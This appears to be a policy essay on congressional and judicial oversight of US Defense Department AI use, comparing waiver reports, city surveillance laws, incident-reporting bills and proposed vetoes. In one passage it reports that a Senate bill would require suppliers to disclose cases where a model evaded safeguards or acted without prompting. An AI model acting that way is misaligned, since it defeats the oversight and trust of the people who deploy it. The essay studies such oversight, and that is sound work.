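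Toh (2025), in *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions*, explains that section 1061 of the act for 2026 makes the department report each waiver of the directive, with a description of the weapon, the reason and the expected duration. The directive sets no expiry date for waivers, but the department now at least has to estimate how long each one will last. If a waiver expected to last six months were still in force after two years, a committee could ask why.

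Toh calls this a small but critical step, but points out that Congress did not limit the waivers. The deputy secretary can report that an urgent need justified skipping the senior review and give the same reason for the next ten weapons. Any objection has to come from the committee, because outsiders are not allowed to see the report. A chairman who wants the weapon in service quickly may welcome the waiver.

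Congress can penalize officials for failing to file reports. In the 2026 defence act, it withheld a quarter of the travel budget of Hegseth's office until the department handed over video of its strikes on boats and some overdue documents. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, writes that several provisions in the Senate's version of the next defence act restrict officials' travel until they meet set objectives. Withholding travel money is a sensible penalty because it inconveniences the officials who are late without affecting the troops.

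### Police surveillance in New York and Oakland

American cities are a useful comparison because they have tried both publication and prior approval for police technology, though a city council has far more time to consider each purchase than Congress does.

New York City's Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology (POST) Act of 2020 requires the police to publish a draft policy 90 days before they use a new surveillance technology, take public comments for 45 days and then publish a final version. The police commissioner has to consider the comments but can reject all of them, and nobody votes on the technology. The city's inspector general for the police must audit compliance every year.

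In the first audit, in November 2022, the inspector general found that the published policies mostly had the required parts, but their language was so general that readers could learn little about each tool. The police had also grouped related technologies under a single policy, which could let them introduce a new device without the notice and comments the act was meant to guarantee. When they tested a security robot in the Times Square subway station in 2023, they added it to their existing camera policy.

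The audit eventually led the City Council to amend the act in 2025, so that the policies have to distinguish between separate technologies. Correcting this drafting gap took five years and a new law, and the police could use their tools throughout.

Oakland, California, passed an ordinance in 2018 that requires the police to get the city council's approval for a proposed technology and a policy on its use. The police must first take the proposal to a Privacy Advisory Commission made up of residents. They must also report on the technology every year, and residents can sue if the city breaks the ordinance. The council banned face recognition in 2019 and predictive policing in 2021.

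The gate has not worked perfectly. In 2021 the commission's chair, Brian Hofer, sued the city, alleging among other things that the police had not delivered required reports on their licence plate readers. In December 2025 the council approved a contract for Flock Safety cameras after the commission declined to recommend it. The council was entitled to do this because the commission only advises, and voters can hold council members responsible for the decision.

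Staff may also not recognise what they are buying. *Municipal Surveillance Regulation and Algorithmic Accountability* (Young, Katell and Krafft, 2019) examined a similar ordinance in Seattle and found cases in which city employees did not realise that a surveillance tool relied on machine learning. A council may therefore approve a camera without knowing that it has also approved the software that interprets the pictures. A city can also loosen its own rule. In March 2024, San Francisco's voters let the police use new surveillance technology for a year before submitting a policy.

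Police paperwork is incomplete under both disclosure laws and approval laws, but approval laws give the police a reason to complete it. In Oakland, a department that wants a new camera needs a policy good enough to win a vote. New York doesn't require a vote, so a vague policy delays the camera no longer than a precise one.

### What the department has disclosed about its AI contracts

When the department announced its agreements for classified networks in May 2026, it named the companies and two network tiers, Impact Levels 6 and 7. It also said that more than 1.3 million of its staff had used GenAI.mil in five months, writing tens of millions of prompts and deploying hundreds of thousands of AI agents. These figures measure how much people used the platform, but they don't show whether anyone had reviewed a use, objected to it or stopped it.

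Warren had already asked for details in a letter on 23 March. Her July letter contains ten questions, and several are specific enough that the answers would make a useful report. She asked whether all eight companies had accepted identical terms, and whether the department uses AI to analyse bulk datasets that contain U.S. nationals' data. She also asked whether it buys commercial location data and runs AI on it, which the department could answer with "yes" or "no".

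Senator Warren wanted replies by 20 July, unclassified as far as possible. It is unclear whether the department ever answered. She could not compel it to on her own, because only a committee can issue a subpoena and her party was in the minority. She could delay nominations and raise the subject at hearings, but Hegseth may reasonably have preferred that to publishing the contracts.

The Freedom of Information Act is a stronger tool for readers because it lets anyone request records and ask a judge to order their release. The Intercept used it, with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, to obtain its 400 pages of contract papers. Officials blacked out the descriptions of work added to the agreements, citing military secrecy and the companies' confidentiality. Judges usually accept the government's view of what must be classified, so contesting the redactions in court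 might not reveal much more.

Even so, the lawsuit revealed more than Warren's letters did. It showed, for instance, that OpenAI's contract has a section on oversight, so a committee can now ask for that section by name. But in such a case, a court can only order the government to release a document. If the department had ignored the hidden section, the newspaper could do nothing except report that fact.

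Officials also withhold documents about unclassified work. 404 Media's *Air Force Documents on Gen AI Test Are Just Whole Pages* describes a request for records on the Air Force Research Laboratory's $109,490 purchase of a generative AI tool from Ask Sage. Although the work was unclassified, the laboratory released page after page that was entirely blacked out and would not say what the research was for.

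### The Senate bill on incident reports

On 29 September 2026 Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would make large suppliers report to the department. According to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026), the bill covers a company that holds or seeks defence contracts for AI worth at least $100 million in total, if it has spent at least $1 billion on AI research over three years or uses a model from a company that has. An integrator that builds on Claude or ChatGPT would therefore count, even if it does no research of its own.

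Suppliers would have to describe how they vet staff, who can reach the model's weights and how they guard against theft and sabotage. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, adds that they would have to disclose past cases in which a model evaded safeguards or acted without prompting. They would have to report a serious security incident, such as the theft of a model's weights, within 72 hours of discovering it. They would have to report a material weakness or worrying behaviour within seven days of discovering that it was material. They would also have to certify at least every 90 days that their information was still accurate and complete.

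This duty is well designed because the deadlines are short, a company that knowingly made a false certification to the government could be prosecuted, and the department could switch to another supplier. The secretary would also have to tell the armed services committees about the most serious incidents within seven days of learning of them.

The reports would cover suppliers' security and their models' behaviour, not how the government uses the models. If an intelligence office used a perfectly secure model to map Americans' friendships, no supplier would have an incident to report. Banks presented the bill as a way to stop insider threats and protect America's lead in AI, so this gap reflects the bill's purpose rather than a mistake.

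The idea grew out of a much broader bill that Gillibrand introduced in June, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, which would regulate the department's own conduct. The secretary would have to notify the committees 15 days before the first use of a new category of high-consequence AI, such as support for lethal targeting, and identify the people accountable for it. In extraordinary circumstances, the secretary could instead notify them within 48 hours after deployment, with an explanation.

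The June bill would also forbid the department to use AI for "link analysis" of the contacts and movements of U.S. persons inside the country, which closely matches the phone-location project. But the last item in the bill's list of six ends with an exception for activity that federal law expressly authorises, and a department lawyer could argue that the exception applies to the whole list.

Its section on incident reports includes no penalty for a supplier that fails to file one. Suppliers would send the reports to the under secretary for research and engineering, currently Emil Michael. Michael wrote the case for excluding Anthropic, so the company might hesitate to tell him that a new model had behaved strangely.

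The House's own version, a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, is in the defence bill it passed on 22 July, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs (2026). The law firm Wiley's *New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD* notes that the draft protects someone who reports in good faith from contract penalties only "on the basis of that report alone". An official could still punish a supplier for reporting by citing the report together with something else, so the firm warns that contractors may get less protection than they hope for.

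Banks and Gillibrand's bill went to the Senate Armed Services Committee. It will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first, perhaps as part of the yearly defence act.

### A report that someone could enforce

Congress could require the department to report every six months on how its review bodies and officials disagree about AI. The table uses invented numbers to show what the public version might contain.

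| Entry | Example | How a reader could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Uses that went through review | 120 | An inspector general compares the total with the systems running on the department's networks |
| Uses that skipped review | 6 | The same comparison |
| Written objections by review bodies | 14 | Each review body sends the committees its own count |
| Objections that officials overrode | 9 | The committees compare the total with the override log |
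| Waivers in force, and how many have passed their expected end date | 11 and 4 | The committees compare them with the previous report |

A transparency report has to list objections, overrides and uses that skipped review together. Nine overrides would look alarming if reviewers had objected 14 times, but trivial if they had objected 900 times. If the report left out the uses that skipped review, an office could improve its figures by avoiding the reviewers. The report also has to define an objection, because otherwise reviewers under pressure will start to call their objections "comments". The definition could be any written advice not to proceed, or to proceed only on conditions that the official then rejected.

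A classified annex would go to the defence and intelligence committees and give, for each override, the system, the objection, the date, and the official's name and reason. The name matters because a committee needs a particular person to summon to a hearing. The public version could replace the name with the official's post, or with only a rank if the post is secret. In the phone-location project, the public might learn that an official had overruled a privacy board once that spring, while the committees learned who it was and how many Americans were in the records.

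The department would object that it already writes hundreds of reports for Congress each year and that an enemy could learn from the numbers. The concern about workload has some merit, but the department would need to keep an override log anyway to know what its own officials were doing, and adding up the entries takes little time. An enemy could learn almost nothing about any one weapon from six-month totals for the whole department.

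The report would be due on fixed dates, such as 1 March and 1 September. If the department missed one, the secretary's office would lose access to part of its travel budget from the next day until the report arrived. Congress would write this penalty into the law in advance, so that no committee chairman had to confront the secretary over each late report. For the most sensitive uses, such as AI analysis of purchased data on Americans, the authority to continue could lapse as well.

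An automatic penalty works for a missing report because anyone can see when one is missing, but it would not work for a bad decision, since people can disagree about whether an official was right to override an objection. The department could file on time, report 40 overrides and face no consequences unless enough members of Congress chose to act.

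## Who should hold the power to stop a government use of AI

An official who reports 40 overrides on time can continue all 40 projects unless someone else has the power to stop them. That power could belong to the company that made the model, officials in the department that uses it, or an outsider such as a judge.

A supplier can rule out a use in the contract, or it could interrupt a system already in use. If the contract rules out, for example, using phone records to map who meets whom, the department knows this before it signs and can take the work elsewhere. But if the supplier cuts off a targeting model while aircraft are in the air, the department has no time to find a substitute, and people may die.

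Some limits fall between a restriction set in advance and a power to interrupt. A developer trains a refusal into a model before delivery, but an officer may discover it only halfway through a task. A classifier that the supplier can tighten at any time is closer to a power to interrupt, even if the supplier means to tighten it rarely. The most important factor is whether the department learns of a limit early enough to plan around it.

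### The department's case against a supplier's veto

At a conference in Washington in March 2026, days after the break with Anthropic, Emil Michael argued that no company should "dictate a new set of policies above and beyond what Congress has passed". According to iTnews, he had been alarmed when he reviewed AI contracts from the Biden years. He described dozens of restrictions in agreements covering the commands responsible for air operations over Iran, China and South America, including a ban on planning any operation that might lead to explosions. If an operator broke the terms, he said, the model could theoretically "just stop in the middle of an operation." He did not name the supplier, but Claude was then the only model on the department's classified systems.

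Part of this argument is that voters choose the people who decide on the use of force but cannot remove Anthropic's directors if a war goes badly. But when a company refuses to sell a tool for some purpose, the government loses one supplier and still decides whether to go ahead. The department can reply that losing its only supplier has the same effect as a veto, and while Claude was the only model on the classified networks, a refusal by Anthropic could have blocked a use for months. That was a good reason to sign up more companies, which the department did in May. With eight suppliers, one refusal matters much less, though the problem would return if all eight refused the same use.

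Michael's fear of a sudden stop is the most persuasive part of the department's case, but it applies to interrupting a use already under way and hardly at all to refusing one in advance. A ban on using a model to plan strikes does not suit an air command, and the sensible response is to negotiate it away, as the department largely had with Anthropic by January. A contract clause cannot switch off a model by itself, and Anthropic had no way to switch off Claude Gov.

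The department can answer that it never knows what a supplier will train into the next model, and that danger persuaded the appeals court in Washington. The department's existing tests of each new model reduce the danger, and keeping another company's model ready would reduce it further. The department needs a backup anyway, because a server failure would also stop an operation. The contract could also keep the supplier's limits but forbid the supplier to suspend any model that a unit is using in combat.

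Michael also assumes that Congress has already set the limits. The Oxford policy researcher Brianna Rosen disagrees in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*. She points to the lack of a statute on autonomous weapons and to software that proposes targets, which militaries already use in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran. She thinks neither law nor policy has properly dealt with what such software means for civilians.

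Congress sometimes chooses to leave a practice legal, and the department could fairly reply that a company has no business correcting that choice. But Congress's silence on purchased data is hard to read as such a choice. In April 2024 the House voted 219 to 199 to stop agencies from buying such records without a court order, and the Senate never voted on the bill.

### The suppliers' case for limits

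Amodei defended the weapons ban by saying that current models are unreliable, and a developer usually knows more than its customers about how its models fail. An officer might reply that the developer knows little about the mission. It has not seen the radar feed or the alternative to the model, which may be an exhausted 20-year-old who makes more errors. A seller that knows about a defect should also normally warn the buyer and let the buyer decide.

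Warnings work only if the buyer has people to check them and time to consider them. Hegseth has cut the department's test office and wants new models soon after their release, so suppliers have some reason to doubt that warnings are enough. Even so, the reliability argument supports only a temporary ban, which the contract could lift once a model passes a named test. The argument also doesn't justify a ban on mass surveillance, because the danger there comes from models that work well.

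On surveillance, the suppliers argue that the law has fallen behind what a model can do with purchased records. But companies choose which gaps in the law to fill. Rosen points out that neither Anthropic's agreement nor OpenAI's prohibited mass surveillance of foreigners, which has long worried America's allies.

Limits set by a supplier are fragile. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions in negotiation, and Google deleted its promise on weapons and surveillance from its own principles. A supplier can fairly say that a partial limit is better than none and that the limit binds only the supplier's own product, but it would be unwise to rely on a company for lasting protection against mass surveillance.

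The simplest argument for giving AI companies this power is that any seller may decline a use. In 2016 Pfizer barred the sale of its products for lethal injections, as many other drug manufacturers already had. Executions remained lawful, but several states struggled to carry them out. Some bought from small pharmacies that mix their own drugs, or passed laws to hide their suppliers' names. Alabama began using nitrogen gas in 2024.

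Supporters of the death penalty could complain that companies had obstructed a policy their legislatures had approved. The manufacturers were still within their rights, and the states found other ways to carry out executions. The case suggests that when a whole industry refuses, a determined government may become more secretive about what it buys, which would be a bad result if the same happened with AI surveillance.

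A company has less right to decline a use of its model after delivering it. It has taken the department's money and let officers come to depend on the model, so it owes them more than a company that never signed a contract. That obligation should rule out any interruption in combat. But a two-day pause in mapping Americans' contacts would harm almost nobody, so a supplier could reasonably ask for the right to suspend that one use.

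### The case for Congress or an independent body

Rosen does not think a contract can settle these questions. She writes that OpenAI and the department negotiated their safeguards hurriedly, in private and without congressional oversight. The people in the phone records had no part in the talks. If neither the buyer nor the seller represents them, Congress should set the limits, and someone who works for neither side should apply them.

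Congress has a poor record of setting limits quickly. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) describes what the defence authorisation act for 2026 requires on AI. The defence department must form a team of officials, who have until June 2027 to write a framework for assessing models and until January 2028 to assess the major systems. Suppliers will have replaced most of today's models by then. A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year, so a secret targeting tool with 40 users could go unassessed.

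The same act created a committee to prepare for much more advanced AI, but gave it no staff or budget of its own. Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign by the end of June that it had met, or even that the department had set it up. In both cases Congress left the department to write its own rules. Defenders of a bigger role for Congress can reply that technical standards take time, but that a law forbidding a use, or naming the person who must approve it, can be a few lines long.

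Members of an independent body must also be able to keep their jobs after disagreeing with the President. The dismissals at the privacy board suggest that a fixed term offers little protection. The head of GAO is much safer from dismissal but cannot give orders to executive agencies. Federal judges have life tenure and can refuse government requests. Some already sit on the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which has ruled on secret surveillance applications since 1978. Congress could require that court's approval before an agency runs AI over purchased records from more than, say, 10,000 Americans' phones.

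Critics of the court complain that it usually hears only the government's side and turns down few applications. Since 2015 it has been able to appoint outside lawyers to argue against the government in some cases, and Congress could make this routine in cases about bulk data. Judges would be a worse choice for approving weapons, because the evidence is mostly engineering and they have no experience testing weapons.

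### The case against any new veto

Delay is the most obvious drawback of a new veto. If a board takes a month to approve a change to a drone's software, troops may spend that month facing jamming that the new software would have beaten. An urgent procedure with a review afterwards can deal with this, provided someone checks how often officials use it. A month's delay matters less for the phone map, because officials hunting a particular attacker could seek an ordinary warrant for that person's records.

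Opponents of a veto also raise a weak objection to using judges, which is that every reviewer is one more person who could leak the secret. More than a million Americans already hold top-secret clearances, and Edward Snowden was a contractor, not a member of the court that supervised the NSA.

False alarms are a more serious problem with a veto. In the invented example of 100 proposals, the veto blocked nine safe ones, and real reviewers might do worse. People blame a reviewer who approves a tool that causes a disaster but seldom notice one who blocks a useful tool, so a cautious reviewer will block too much. Narrow triggers for the veto and a right of appeal would limit the damage.

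Reviewers can also become too lenient and approve nearly everything. Few people understand both AI and classified operations, and most who do have worked for the department or one of its suppliers and may want to do so again. Judges have less to gain from pleasing either side, but they depend more on what the agency tells them.

The hardest objection to answer is that a veto blurs responsibility. If a targeting system kills the wrong people today, Hegseth cannot blame an outside board for letting him field it, but he could if a board with a veto had approved the system. Congress could specify that approval is no defence for the official who asked for it, but a committee investigating the deaths would still have more trouble assigning blame. Undivided responsibility is worth little, however, if the secretary can keep the records secret and only the President is likely to remove him.

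These drawbacks depend heavily on the use. An outside veto over the phone map would do little harm, because the work can usually wait and a judge can understand what the agency proposes. A veto over individual strikes would be dangerous, and no outsider should have one. New weapons are a harder case, because an outsider could refuse one before it is fielded without endangering an operation, but would need far more technical help than a judge has.

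### The defence bill for fiscal 2027

Congress has started to consider statutory limits. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2027 on 10 June 2026. *Senate Bill 4784* (U.S. Senate, 2026) has one section on autonomous weapons and AI policy and another on human oversight of the use of force. According to Arms Control Today, operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon and shut it down, and the department would have to keep records of how the weapon selected its targets. AI could play no part in a decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

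The committee's Republican majority accepted language that largely follows a bill by two Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed. That bill, the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), details who would decide what, although the committee changed at least some of the wording.

Coons and Reed's bill requires approval from one official at each stage, while Directive 3000.09 requires approval from three. The under secretary for research and engineering, currently Michael, must verify the design before prototyping and the system before fielding. For the second check, the under secretary must consult the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs but does not need the vice chairman's agreement. The bill would make the review harder to abolish but easier for a system to pass, unless the department kept its other approvals.

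In other respects the bill is stricter than the directive. A weapon needs a new approval every three years. The review rules omit the directive's waiver, which the deputy secretary can grant for urgent military need. Their only waiver lets the under secretary delay an updated legal review during a real conflict or for a "compelling national interest". The review also covers AI that is not part of an autonomous weapon, though an exception for autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems" could exempt much of that AI.

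One provision would give Congress something close to a veto. The secretary could exempt a weapon from the bill's requirements even if no human continuously monitors it, after finding that it is safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives. But the secretary would first have to notify the four defence committees, two in each chamber, and the exemption would fail if any of them objected within 30 days.

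A court might strike down an arrangement that lets one congressional committee block a government use of AI. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that Congress can overrule an executive decision only by passing a law, which both chambers must approve and send to the President. A committee's objection doesn't meet that requirement. The department might comply anyway, as agencies have often done under similar arrangements since 1983, because the same committees control its money.

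The bill bans lethal force by autonomous weapons "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment" but does not specify how much judgment a person must exercise. The two levels it defines rank weapons by how much danger a failure would cause. The committee's requirements for supervision and a means of shutting the weapon down fill part of this gap.

Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the committee's bill would also ban the use of AI to monitor, track, profile or target people in the United States. In Coons and Reed's version, such monitoring needs a warrant, and the rule applies "regardless of the origin of the data used", which seems to cover records from a broker. But the rule has an exception for "activities conducted in accordance with applicable provisions of law". If existing law lets the department buy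 and analyse the phone records, the exception probably does too, which was also a weakness of OpenAI's February terms.

Arms Control Today found the committee's protections against domestic surveillance less specific than those in rival Democratic bills. Kirsten Gillibrand's June bill, which includes the ban on link analysis, would also keep AI out of nuclear targeting and launches. Adam Schiff's bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would set design and safety requirements for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

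The committee would also make the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation responsible for ensuring that these systems work in realistic conditions. The administration's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, so the Director might not have the staff to do this.

The defence bill has not become law. A Senate motion to begin debate failed on 14 July, when it received 50 votes to 46 but needed 60, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). The House passed its own version eight days later. Defense Daily's *Defense Watch* reported after Thanksgiving that leaders of the two armed services committees were still negotiating a final text. If they fail, both bills lapse on 3 January 2027. Democrats won both chambers in November and will then take over the committees, and Reed is in line to lead the one that adopted his language.

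### Bills that would let the government block companies' models

Three other proposals contain a power to stop AI, but it applies to the companies that build the models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published in the newsletter Transformer, compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

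Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and includes no binding federal safety standards. Both rely on independent organisations to check the models. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two House Democrats and a Republican, would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before anyone uses them, even internally. It would let the commerce secretary block a model's release, and could limit how fast a company's models improve. The secretary's emergency power to halt a model would take effect almost at once, but most other measures would take 18 months.

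As Hashim and colleagues describe them, none of the three restrains the government's own use of AI. The July version of the FRONTIER Act, for example, covers entities that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, according to a summary from Rep. Trahan's office (2026). An intelligence office that runs its phone-location project on another organisation's model has not trained one, so the Act would not cover it. If the regulator blocked a model, the office might have to choose a different one, but it could use any approved model for the map.

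| Proposal | Who decides | What they could stop | Who could overrule them | Limits the government's own use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coons and Reed's bill, review | The under secretary for research and engineering | Prototyping or fielding of an autonomous weapon or other covered AI | The secretary of defense, as the under secretary's superior | Yes |
| Coons and Reed's bill, exemption | Any one of four committees of Congress | The exemption for a weapon that no human continuously monitors | A court, by striking down the provision | Yes |
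| FRONTIER Act | A regulator in the Commerce Department | A dangerous model | The President, who directs the department | No |
| MONITOR Act | A regulator in the Commerce Department | The release of any advanced model without approval | The President | No |
| SAFE AI Act | The commerce secretary | The release of a dangerous model | The President | No |

These bills could even weaken a supplier's position. A company that refused the Defense Department's terms might need another department's permission to release its next model, and both departments answer to the same President. After what happened to Anthropic, a careful company would have to consider that risk. Congress could reduce it by requiring written safety reasons for every refusal, giving the company a quick appeal to a court, and forbidding the regulator to consider a company's dealings with other agencies. With those limits, a power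 to block dangerous models may well be worth having, but it would not protect the people in the phone records.

For now, companies' main safety commitments come from a voluntary accord that their chief executives signed with Trump in September and that relies largely on auditors, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself and resists anything that might slow it down. Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, which is 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. By mid-November, Democrats and their allies had won at least 255 seats in the House and 55 in the Senate.

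Limits on the department's own use of AI have a better chance of becoming law if they are part of the yearly defence act, which Congress almost always passes and presidents rarely veto. Trump did veto the act for 2021, and Congress overrode him with votes from both parties.
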